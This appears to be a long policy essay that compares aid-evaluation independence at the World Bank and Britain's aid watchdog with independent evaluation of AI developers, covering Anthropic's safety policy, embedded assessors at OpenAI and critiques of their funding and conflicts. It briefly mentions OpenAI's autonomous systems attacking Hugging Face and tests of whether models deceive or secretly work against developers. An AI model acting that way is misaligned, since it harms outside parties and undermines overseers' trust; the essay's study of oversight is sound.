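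A Bank team that admits failure risks embarrassment and extra work. For Anthropic, admitting that a model was dangerous could have stopped its main business, because its earlier policy committed it to pause development and release if it reached a capability threshold without the matching safeguards. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a 2026 post for the research organisation GovAI, that this gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, which could leave the public with a misleading picture of the risk.

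According to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could greatly damage the company, with little visible benefit to the public. They therefore felt strong pressure to conclude that the model lacked the capability, or that the safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Having pushed for the change may have influenced that judgement, though admitting to such pressure does not help the company's reputation.

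An example with invented figures shows why a company might under-report. Suppose tests leave it unclear whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. Declaring the threshold crossed would force a pause that prevents the harm but costs the company $2 billion. If the company carries on and the model turns out to be dangerous, the company loses $5 billion and the world as a whole loses $100 billion. A company that counted only its own losses would pause if the chance of danger were above 40 percent (2 ÷ 5), but one that counted everybody's would pause above 2 percent (2 ÷ 100). Between 2 and 40 percent, the company gains by not declaring the threshold crossed, and everyone else loses.

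This can happen without anyone lying. When the evidence could support an estimate of 10 or 50 percent, staff can sincerely settle on the one that keeps the company running. The cost of the required response therefore matters a great deal. If the rule required a $100 million safeguard that worked as well as a pause, the company's own cut-off would fall from 40 to 2 percent. This fits Anthropic's precautionary use of its third level of safeguards, which it was able to build. The strain that Karnofsky describes came from the later levels, which the company saw no way to reach in time without a long pause.

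Williams and Freund thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that releases a model after publishing a report admitting high risk will probably attract less scrutiny, from the public and perhaps a regulator, than one that breaks a promise to pause. Williams and Freund were less worried than some other critics because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also had an escape clause, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Using the clause would have shifted the pressure to another judgement, because Anthropic would then have had a reason to argue that its own model added little to the overall risk.

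On balance, Williams and Freund came to support the change because they prefer openness about constraints to promises that a company will not keep. The new policy probably makes honest reports easier to write. But an honest report reduces risk only if somebody acts on it, and the policy leaves that mostly to Anthropic or to governments, which have so far been slow to act.

A threshold can trigger obligations short of a pause. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require its board's approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level, or commit to minimum spending on its safety goals. Obligations like these are light enough that a company has little reason to conceal that they apply. On automated research, the revision of Anthropic's policy instead removed a lower threshold, for models able to do all the work of a junior researcher. At that point, Anthropic would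 have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy keeps only the higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of past progress into one. The policy therefore lost an intermediate warning, like the yellow light missing at the Bank, although the regular risk reports may supply some of the same analysis.

### Separating learning from judging

The Independent Evaluation Group compares good self-evaluation to the way top chess players review their finished games to find the reason behind each weak move. The World Bank may find this difficult because a project team's completion report, unlike a chess player's analysis, is part of the evidence for its rating.

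An organisation can make room for analysis by holding discussions that don't affect ratings. The World Bank's evaluators recommended regular meetings where staff could safely identify and discuss problems. One team working on public-private partnerships had already begun to meet halfway through its projects and use lessons from earlier ones to deal with new difficulties. The World Bank Group's insurance arm presented its self-evaluations at seminars and used them to train new colleagues. The Bank later proposed relying less on ratings when judging the combined results of its work in a country.

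Staff may discuss failures frankly in the meeting but describe them vaguely in the report, so that outsiders learn even less than before. An organisation can limit this risk by deciding in advance what it must disclose. For example, an AI developer might let its staff discuss who misjudged a test without recording names, but require them to publish every result of that test.

### Credit for early warnings

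World Bank data suggest that an early warning can help a project. A 2013 study by Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay found that projects that teams flagged in the first half of their lives, and that were no longer in trouble in the second, had an 83 percent chance of a satisfactory result. Projects that were never flagged had a 75 percent chance. The comparison favours the flagged projects because it leaves out those whose problems continued. Even so, it gives managers good reason to treat an early flag as a sign of competence.

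The Bank could reward candour by scoring forecasts. Team leaders already rate a project's likelihood of success in the status report, so the Bank could ask them for a percentage and later compare it with the result. Suppose the penalty is the square of the error, and a team leader believes the chance of success is 60 percent. Reporting 90 percent gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Reporting 60 percent gives 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, the lowest possible. The leader therefore does best by reporting honestly, as long as a low forecast doesn't bring a bigger penalty of its own, such as hostile questions from a manager.

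The median gap between approval and review is nine years, so the score might also arrive after the leader had moved on. Short-term forecasts would work better, such as whether half the clinics will have working refrigerators by June. An AI developer could likewise forecast, before testing a model, how likely the model is to cross each threshold. The developer's competitors release new models every few months, so outsiders could soon see whether its forecasts are usually too low.

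Giving staff credit just for flagging problems is easier to game. A team could report a minor delay, fix it in a week and get the credit. Managers would have to check that the problem was serious enough to threaten the project's objectives.

### Protected reporting

When a whole organisation benefits from staying silent about a failure, one person inside it may have to report it. *Protected reporting* lets staff raise a concern without fear of punishment, either anonymously or under rules that forbid retaliation. Anthropic keeps an anonymous channel through which staff can report possible violations of its policy. According to Williams and Freund, it also gives unredacted risk reports to staff with ordinary clearance, and a third party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Wide access to the full reports helps because people can only notice omissions if they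 can read what the company wrote.

A channel for reporting violations covers only breaches of the company's policy. A researcher who believed that Anthropic was releasing a model with unacceptable risks could once have cited its commitment to pause. Under the new policy, the same release might not be a violation, so the researcher would have nothing to report. The channel would be more useful if staff could also use it to raise concerns that a risk report was misleading.

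Anonymity is also weak in a small team. If only five people ran a test, a report that someone misrepresented it has five possible authors. Reports can come late, too. People inside the World Bank reported irregularities in its *Doing Business* data more than two and a half years after managers pushed up China's score.

Protected reporting works best against deliberate concealment, when at least one person knows the official account is false. It helps much less when everyone is too optimistic or the data were never collected. At the Bank, where weak evidence contributed to most downgrades, an anonymous hotline would probably have missed much of the problem.

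### Evaluations that nobody requires

Bank staff valued voluntary evaluations more than mandatory ones. Teams chose to run impact evaluations when they wanted to learn something, invested in good data for them and trusted the results. In the 2015 fiscal year, 82 impact evaluations went through the Bank's first stage of review. The evaluators concluded that staff wanted to learn when the conditions were right, and recommended more voluntary evaluations, including studies comparing several projects in one sector or country.

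Voluntary studies cannot replace the compulsory reports. Donors paid for most of the studies through special funds, and the choice of projects depended on those donors' interests and on which teams volunteered, so the results do not show how the Bank's projects perform in general. For the same reason, the evaluation department does not validate the studies. Making them compulsory might also ruin what staff liked about them. The aid workers Vogel interviewed feared this would happen to theories of change.

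AI developers run voluntary studies too, such as Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological risks. But a company that chooses its own questions may avoid the one whose answer would embarrass it most. An issuer of AI guidelines could reduce this risk by choosing the questions itself, promising that the answers would not lead to penalties, and publishing the names of developers that decline to take part.

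## What makes an evaluator independent

An outside check on a self-evaluation works only if the checker can reach an unwelcome conclusion without suffering for it. Suppose the health ministry hires a consulting firm to evaluate its measles programme. The firm has never worked in the district and has no stake in the vaccine. But the ministry chose the firm, wrote its questions, will read the draft first, and will need another evaluation in a few years.

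The firm earns $30,000 profit on each evaluation and hopes to win five more. Even without any threat from the ministry, a harsh report that lowered its chance of winning each one by 20 percentage points would cost the firm an expected $30,000 (5 × 0.2 × $30,000), as much as it earned from the current job.

### The development banks' criteria

The heads of evaluation at the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and five other development lenders meet as the Evaluation Cooperation Group. In 1996 a task force on the development banks recommended that evaluation units issue their final reports without clearance from anyone outside the unit. The group adopted a fuller, four-part framework in 2003, and its *Template for Assessing the Independence of Evaluation Organizations* lists indicators for each part. It draws on auditing codes and on the OECD's 1991 principles for evaluating aid.

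*Organisational independence* means that evaluators work outside the chain of command of the people they judge. *Behavioural independence* means that they are able and willing to publish candid, critical reports. *Protection from outside interference* means that nobody else decides how they design a study, spend their budget or word their conclusions. *Avoidance of conflicts of interest* covers conflicts arising from an evaluator's investments, past work, hopes of future employment, family ties and political prejudices.

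An evaluator can have one kind of independence and lack another. A firm hired by a ministry, for example, is organisationally separate from the ministry but may have reason to fear it. BetterEvaluation, which publishes guidance on evaluation methods, notes that hiring an external team does not necessarily produce behavioural independence, because contractors may worry that they will lose future work if their report is negative.

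Whether a particular evaluator is independent depends on whom it reports to, who pays it, who sets its agenda, who controls what it publishes, and where its staff may work next. The Evaluation Cooperation Group's *Good Practice Standards on Independence of International Financial Institutions' Central Evaluation Departments* (2010) covers all five points for the banks' own evaluation departments. Under these standards, the department reports to the bank's governing board, not to its managers, and the board approves its budget. The department draws up its own work programme after consulting managers, who have no direct control over it. Managers may comment on a report but cannot block it or restrict its contents.

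The head normally serves a fixed term, and only the board may end it early, for poor performance or misconduct. Afterwards the head may not take a staff job at the bank. Ordinary evaluators may move to other departments, but they may not evaluate projects they were once responsible for, and their critical findings must not harm their careers. The group also requires unrestricted access to the bank's staff and records during an evaluation, which the five questions leave out.

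### Inside the bank, reporting to its board

Reviewers at the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) do not answer to the managers whose projects they rate. The value of this independence is clearest in comparison with the Bank's *Doing Business* team, which worked under managers who wanted China and Saudi Arabia to rank higher.

The design protects evaluators from managers better than from the board. The World Bank's directors represent the governments that own it, some of which also borrow from it, and they approve the loans that IEG later evaluates. If an evaluation blamed a large shareholder or the board's own decisions, the directors might not accept the kind of criticism they expect managers to accept.

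Being inside an organization gives evaluators influence over it. In the 1990s IEG's predecessor, the Operations Evaluation Department, reported that the share of successful projects had fallen from the 80 percent typical of most of the 1980s to 65 percent by its 1994 report. *New governance strategies* (Best 2014) explains that the Bank's new president, James Wolfensohn, was concerned about the decline and made better performance a priority. In 1999 he launched a new approach to aid that relied more on borrowing governments' own commitment to reforms, an idea the department had helped develop. The department's work was not the only cause of the change, since charities and major shareholder governments were also pressing for it. The department had also changed its measures of success over the years, so part of the decline may not have been real. Still, an outside critic with the same figures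 would probably have had more trouble getting the president's attention.

### Outside the ministry, reporting to Parliament

Britain set up the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI) in 2011 to examine how the government spends its aid. The commission reports to Parliament through the International Development Committee of the House of Commons, and its staff do not work for the ministry they review. A 2015 law requires independent evaluation of British aid, which the commission provides.

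The government still decides how much money the commission gets. In January 2026 the development minister, Baroness Chapman, told the committee that the government was reconsidering how to scrutinise aid, and aid groups feared that it would close the commission. An earlier review under Foreign Secretary Dominic Raab had also put the commission's future in doubt before concluding in its favour, Devex reported. In March ministers confirmed that the commission would continue but with a much smaller budget, according to ICAI's *Government confirms continuing role for aid watchdog* (2026).

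In June, Sarah Champion, chair of the International Development Committee, protested that the government had cut the commission's budget by 40 percent from 1 April after giving notice on 16 March (International Development Committee, *Correspondence to the Foreign Secretary and the Duchy of Lancaster*, 2026). Staff costs were likely to fall by nearly half in real terms, but ministers had consulted the commission only about its programme budget. The commission had to drop reviews from its agreed plan. Champion warned that misuse of funds was now more likely to go unnoticed.

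In the International Development Committee's *Correspondence from the Minister of State for International Development & Africa* (2026), Chapman defended the cut as matching the fall in aid. Aid is also due to fall by 40 percent as a share of national income. This defence is reasonable if the government runs 40 percent fewer programmes. If it runs the same number with less money in each, the commission can review fewer of them, because studying a £60 million programme costs about as much as studying a £100 million one. The commission's programme budget is now £5.04 million over three years, or £1.68 million a year.

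Nobody has shown that ministers cut ICAI's budget to punish it, but commissioners who know that the government can do this have a reason to be careful. ICAI still publishes critical reviews, though. Its review of 24 November 2026 found that Britain's development partnerships needed clearer goals and a plan to protect expertise.

The Center for Global Development has proposed making appointments to the commission less political and having it check the quality of the ministry's own evaluations instead of evaluating projects itself. The commission would then work like IEG's validators. This would stretch a small budget further but make the commission more dependent on what the ministry chose to evaluate.

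### Do independent evaluators give lower ratings?

A simple comparison of average ratings can mislead. If an agency's consultants rate 80 percent of projects satisfactory and its independent evaluators rate 60 percent satisfactory, the consultants may be too generous, or the agency may be sending its most troubled projects to the independent evaluators. A fair comparison would have both groups rate the same projects, or assign projects to them at random.

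New York's hiring law led to something close to the first kind of test, because the city's department and the state's auditors reviewed the same companies. The auditors found far more potential violations. Unlike them, the department was judging the results of its own enforcement. Similarly, World Bank reviewers often rate projects lower than the teams that ran them do. Neither comparison isolates the effect of independence, because the second reviewer may also have had more skill or time, or stricter standards of evidence. Both support the view that self-interest affects ratings, but they are weaker evidence on whether a hired consultant is more lenient than an in-house evaluator who answers to a board.

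### What distance costs

Evaluators who keep their distance may know too little about what they are judging. A visitor from Parliament can read the measles programme's accounts, but the nurse may not tell a stranger about the faulty refrigerator. The Evaluation Cooperation Group states that independence "does not mean isolation". It wants evaluation departments to mix people from inside and outside the bank and to discuss their plans widely. *A comment on the self assessment of evaluation independence at DFID*, a paper on Britain's former aid ministry by members of an advisory committee, likewise argues that independent evaluation needs "clout" and that checking the reporting line is not enough.

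Closeness also has drawbacks. Evaluators who expect to return to a lending department are rating their future colleagues, and friends find it awkward to criticise each other. The banks accept this risk for ordinary evaluation staff but not for the head of evaluation. *Evaluation Independence in Organizations*, a literature review informed by experience of managing IEG, concludes that independent and self-evaluation work best in combination. That is plausible, though someone who had managed the system would be inclined to favour that conclusion.

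AI evaluators face a sharper version of this trade-off. Much of the evidence about a new model exists only on its developer's computers, so an evaluator who stays outside the company can test little except the finished product. One who works inside the company learns more but can stay only as long as the company allows.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, several AI companies promised to let in outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outside teams that work within a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise.

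A week later the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, published an open letter that more than 100 people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

- Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
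- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. The company may remove only sensitive material, and only for a limited time.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators, who need funding that will survive an unflattering report.
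- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Most of this matches the development banks' rules. The demand for several evaluators goes further, because a bank usually has one evaluation department, so readers cannot compare two assessments. The banks regulate which jobs their head of evaluation can take next, but the letter has no specific rule about evaluators' next jobs. Several signatories run or work for organisations that hope to do the evaluations, so they were partly setting the terms of their own employment. That doesn't make the terms bad, and many of them would restrict the evaluators as well as the companies.

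The letter cites a longer standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators fill in its checklist and publish it with their results. According to METR (2025), METR staff contributed to the standard.

### The terms OpenAI offered

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named four embedded assessors, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Their terms show how far practice is from the letter. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine a handful of models, OpenAI's internal tests for faults such as deception, and transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It covers computing costs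 but does not otherwise pay Transluce.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so outsiders will learn nothing from the pilot about those models, which may be the most capable. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take complaints to it directly. The banks' evaluators can also bypass managers. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

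Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so.

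Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that conversations with staff matter because they show evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

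In October, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access, and METR will publish the results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is the hardest condition to meet, because an embedded evaluator needs the company's permission to do any work.

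METR's record shows evidence of both constraint and candour. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol. In May, METR (2026) had published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which concluded that the section on automated research did "not adequately" support its conclusion. Its objections included the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have published that review. But readers can see only the criticisms that METR published, so the review shows that METR can be critical, not that it always is.

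### Who pays the AI evaluators

METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, regards this as payment in kind, since use of the models is what the companies sell. Transluce takes philanthropic donations. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 6 percent of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32 percent from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted gifts from their personal wealth. The companies themselves gave it nothing.

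These donors do not control what Transluce writes, and its policy forbids it to accept money on terms that would give them control. But Transluce still depends on their money, and it could lose almost a third of its income if Anthropic's employees disliked a report and stopped giving. Many employees also own shares in their company, so a damaging report could cost them money. A single manager could withdraw a company's donation, whereas several employees would have to stop giving separately to have the same effect.

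Transluce counts a funder as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they gave the money. Someone who left Anthropic last year with a large shareholding would not count, so the 38 percent figure may understate the share of money from people with a stake in these companies. Even so, few aid donors or ministries disclose as much about their own evaluators as Transluce discloses about itself. This openness exposes Transluce to criticism that less open organisations avoid, because critics can quote an exact figure.

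### Bak-Coleman's objections

The most detailed criticism is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, which traces how money and staff move among AI companies, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that people move freely among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if oil or tobacco money flowed the same way.

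METR's own test for conflicts is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. By that test the connections matter even if everyone involved is honest, and even though a map of them cannot show that anyone changed a finding.

People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. A second post, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines that standard and finds five gaps:

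- *Recent and future jobs.* The checklist asks whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time as they evaluate it. Someone who left last month, or is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded "No".
- *Competitors.* The rule against financial control covers the company under evaluation and not its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.
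- *Family, friends and colleagues.* Bak-Coleman thinks the standard is too lenient about these ties.
- *Future access.* An evaluator may soften a report to get invited back.
- *Donors' stakes.* Funders can hold interests in AI companies that the evaluator does not have to disclose.

Other fields address some of these with rules that an evaluator could adopt in a paragraph. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing manufacturer join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations that those ties affect.

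Bak-Coleman's case about the job talks is weaker than it first appears, because METR itself disclosed them, filling a gap in the checklist. But disclosure only helps readers discount a finding. It doesn't remove the evaluator's incentive, and a careful development bank would have taken the person involved off the assignment. The Evaluation Cooperation Group lists seeking a job with the body under evaluation as a conflict that staffing rules should prevent.

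Some of the criticism also applies to the banks, since IEG's ordinary staff may move to lending departments and the Bank pays for its own evaluation. The banks' main advantage is that evaluators' access does not depend on managers' goodwill. Future access is the only one of Bak-Coleman's five gaps that a better checklist cannot close, because the company would still decide whom to invite.

### Political attacks and small circles

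Critics from opposite directions have attacked the same evaluators. SE Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees, far too few to check a company of thousands, and lacks the legal powers of bank supervisors. The point about legal powers is sound, but the evidence in the post doesn't support calling Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie.

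The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) portrays METR and others as partisans seeking control over AI. It objects that METR's chief executive has favoured open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half of its funding from the federal government. The banks' criteria do cover political prejudice, so it is legitimate to ask about an evaluator's politics. But an opinion about immigration has no obvious bearing on whether a model can attack a website. To support its objection, the foundation would need to point to a finding that politics had distorted.

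*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing groups have too many ties to the top companies. Critics have singled out the groups' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers where they do the most good and has long worried about AI. One lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to a researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that the appointment came after the investigation had ended. The spouse therefore had no influence over OpenAI at the time, but the couple may already have expected the appointment.

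The companies argue that the field has always been small and that people who have built these models are the best equipped to test them. This is partly true, and the banks also mix insiders with outsiders. But although a shortage of experts explains the conflicts of interest, they still exist.

### Governments and trusts

A state body avoids some of these problems. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so no AI company can stop its funding, though ministers can, as they showed with the aid commission. State evaluators also withhold some of what they learn, so readers must take part of their case on trust. The institute has publicised a Canadian paper that argues for openness about methods but secrecy about material that could help attackers, such as test data on biological weapons.

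If evaluators had a legal right of access, they would not have to worry about losing an invitation. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, described draft rules that would give evaluators access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the computers that run it, and everything the developer lets its own employees see. If the final rules keep this, the Commission's evaluators can write a harsh report and still return next year, which METR and Transluce cannot be sure of.

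Anthropic has instead tried giving more power to a body above its managers, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors. According to Anthropic, a revision of its safety policy on 29 April 2026 lets the trust request an external review of the company's risk reports, approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, and receive regular briefings. Before that, the policy called for outside review only in narrow circumstances. The trust now resembles a bank's board in one respect, since managers alone no longer decide whether a review takes place or who conducts it. But Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, and these review powers rest on a policy that the company wrote and has revised several times.

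### Five questions, four evaluators

The first column is based on the standards that the World Bank's evaluators agreed on with their peers, and the other columns are based on what each body or its critics have published.

| | Independent Evaluation Group | UK aid commission | METR | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it report to? | The Bank's board | A committee of Parliament | The public | The public and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
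| Who pays? | The Bank, from a budget that the board approves | The government, which cut the budget by 40 percent in 2026 | Donors, plus free use of companies' models | Donors, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic; OpenAI covers computing |
| Who sets the agenda? | Its own staff, after consulting the board and managers | The commission, though the cut forced it to drop reviews | METR, within the access a company grants | Transluce and OpenAI, which decides on further access |
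| Who controls publication? | Its head, under a policy that the board approves | The commission | METR, but OpenAI had to approve a post in June 2026 | Transluce, but OpenAI may request removals and nothing may appear on internal models |
| Who picks its people, and where may they go next? | The board picks the head, who may not join the Bank's staff afterwards | The government appoints the commissioners | METR hires; one evaluator of Anthropic was discussing a job there | Transluce hires, OpenAI approves; OpenAI's protocols include cool-off periods |

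### Gaps the banks have closed

The banks made publication independent of managers by taking away their power to approve reports while still letting them comment. Comments catch factual errors, and the evaluators decide which to accept. An AI company could do the same, with a short list of things it may remove, such as customers' data or instructions useful to attackers. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR told readers that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. Any evaluator could copy this practice with little effort, and it lets readers know when a removal affects the conclusions without revealing what was removed.

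Fixed terms and limits on later jobs are also easy to copy, at least for the leaders of an evaluation. A lead evaluator might agree not to work for the company for two years afterwards. This shrinks the pool of candidates, since a company can pay more than a non-profit and some good researchers would refuse the restriction. The banks reduced this problem by applying their ban only to the head. A team of six needs to apply the ban more widely than a large department does, because each member has more influence on the result.

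An evaluator's funding is harder to protect. The Evaluation Cooperation Group recommends a clear policy that preserves the evaluation budget at a set level or proportion. A fixed proportion of aid would have given the UK commission more warning but would not have saved it, because its budget would still have fallen by the same 40 percent. A fixed level over several years would have protected the reviews the commission had already planned.

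AI evaluators could draw on a common fund instead of donations. Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for AI companies to pool money for independent assessments, arguing that philanthropy is unpredictable and insufficient. Suppose a law made five developers each pay $10 million a year into such a fund, and the fund's board hired the evaluators. A developer that disliked a report could not cut its payment or choose a more lenient evaluator. All five developers might still prefer lenient evaluators, so most of the board would have to come from outside the industry. If payments were voluntary, a developer could respond to a harsh report by leaving the fund, and evaluators would have a reason to soften their findings, like an aid evaluation firm that hopes a ministry will hire it again.

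## How findings change decisions, or fail to

Even when evaluators are free to publish unfavorable findings, somebody has to act on them. In an aid agency, that is usually a manager who did not ask for the evaluation and has already planned the year's work. Agencies have therefore created procedures that require managers to respond.

### From recommendation to action record

Suppose independent evaluators find that much of the vaccine in a ministry's measles programme spoils before it reaches the villages, and recommend that the ministry keep it cold until it arrives. The ministry's managers then write a *management response*, a formal reply that accepts or rejects each recommendation and says what they will do. The evaluators track those promises in an *action record*, which they update each year until the work is finished or the tracking period ends.

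World Bank managers used to turn each recommendation they accepted from the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) into an action plan with targets. For four years they reported their progress, IEG gave its own rating on a scale from negligible to complete, and a committee of the Bank's board reviewed the results. The Bank does not have to take IEG's advice, and the record covered only recommendations that managers had accepted at least in part.

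A plan can leave out much of the recommendation it is meant to carry out. Suppose the ministry accepts the advice about the vaccine and plans to print a guide to refrigerator maintenance and train 200 nurses. It does both within a year, so an evaluator who compares the work with the plan must rate it complete. A donor that counted accepted recommendations or completed plans would record a success, even though the electricity still fails every April and the vaccine still spoils.

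The Bank introduced this weakness in 2011. Until then, IEG had rated how far managers adopted each recommendation. IEG and the managers agreed to rate progress against the managers' plans instead, because a plan left less doubt about what managers had promised.

### A dispute over the word "substantial"

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) tracked 146 recommendations from 23 evaluations in its annual review (World Bank, 2018). Of the 44 in their fourth and final year of tracking, it rated implementation complete for 20 percent, high for 32 percent and substantial for 41 percent. IEG concluded that managers' plans did not always match the intent of its recommendations, so managers could complete a plan without doing much about the problem.

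The Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, disputed this at the launch, according to Devex's *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report*. She thought it was good news that managers had made at least substantial progress on more than 90 percent of the recommendations, and denied that managers did not take the advice seriously. IEG's head, Caroline Heider, wanted more engagement from management but agreed that both sides should focus on fewer, more important actions.

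The contents of the plans are better evidence than the percentages, which cannot be used to settle the argument because they measure progress on plans that the managers wrote themselves. IEG examined the 47 actions that managers had promised after two evaluations, one on forestry and one on climate adaptation. Five were workshops or training events, four of which never took place. Staff produced most of the 10 guides and tools and the 11 studies they had promised, but their colleagues made little use of them. Only nine actions were meant to change the nature or design of projects, and these brought significant changes in some areas but not others.

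IEG was a party to the dispute, and two evaluations are a small sample. But managers' remarks in focus groups support its main point. They said they usually took the actions from work they had already planned, and that they were reluctant to promise anything ambitious because nobody could revise a plan during the four years. Both managers and evaluators described the yearly updates as box-ticking.

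Managers also judged their own progress more generously than IEG did. In the first year of tracking, they rated progress on 59 percent of recommendations as substantial or better, while IEG rated 30 percent that highly. Managers stopped tracking about 18 percent of all recommendations before IEG agreed that the work was done. The Bank Group's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation, accounted for 85 percent of those.

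IEG reviewed 59 environmental recommendations from evaluations completed between the 2008 and 2016 fiscal years, and judged that managers had carried out 47 percent of them to a high degree or completely. Managers usually followed advice that required only a document, such as new guidance, but made partial progress where staff incentives had to change. Policy advice was more likely to influence a revision already under way than to start one. Managers made the least progress on advice to measure the Bank's own environmental effects, which is a problem for the feedback cycle because later evaluations depend on those measurements.

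In 2020 the Bank abandoned the action plans. According to the Independent Evaluation Group's *Management Action Record*, managers and evaluators also stopped rating progress and instead described how close the Bank had come to the outcome each recommendation sought. The group's current account of the process, *Post Evaluation Actions*, again includes a rating, now of progress towards those outcomes. Printing a guide or training nurses is therefore no longer enough on its own to show progress. The change also brings back some of the ambiguity that the Bank tried to remove in 2011, because people can disagree more easily about whether an outcome is near than about whether a workshop took place.

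### How aid officials revise their beliefs

A manager can accept a recommendation and still believe that the programme works. The growth of impact evaluation rests on the hope that officials will change their minds by about the right amount when they read new evidence. Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested this on people who work in aid in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*

A simple equation describes how people update their estimates: new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (result − old estimate). The fraction *k* is the weight a person gives to the new result. According to probability theory, *k* should be *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the variance of the person's own belief and *b* is the variance of the study's estimate. For example, an official might expect a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and then read a study that found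 5, with a standard error of 1. The official's estimate should move halfway, to 4. If the study's standard error were 3, *k* would be 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and the estimate should rise only to 3.2.

The researchers surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops on impact evaluation run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, or at the two banks' headquarters. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were divided almost evenly between aid agency staff and researchers. Participants imagined a programme of cash transfers or school meals in a place where 90 percent of children were already enrolled, and assigned probabilities to its possible effects. They then saw two invented study results and assigned probabilities again. The researchers randomly varied whether one of the results was two points better or two points worse than the participant's average guess. They also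 varied the confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise each result is.

Participants gave good news more weight than bad news. The difference in *k* was about 0.17, but when the researchers kept only answers with a *k* between 0 and 1, it shrank to about 0.08, which could be chance. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, but this result was noisier and was clear in only one of three main tests.

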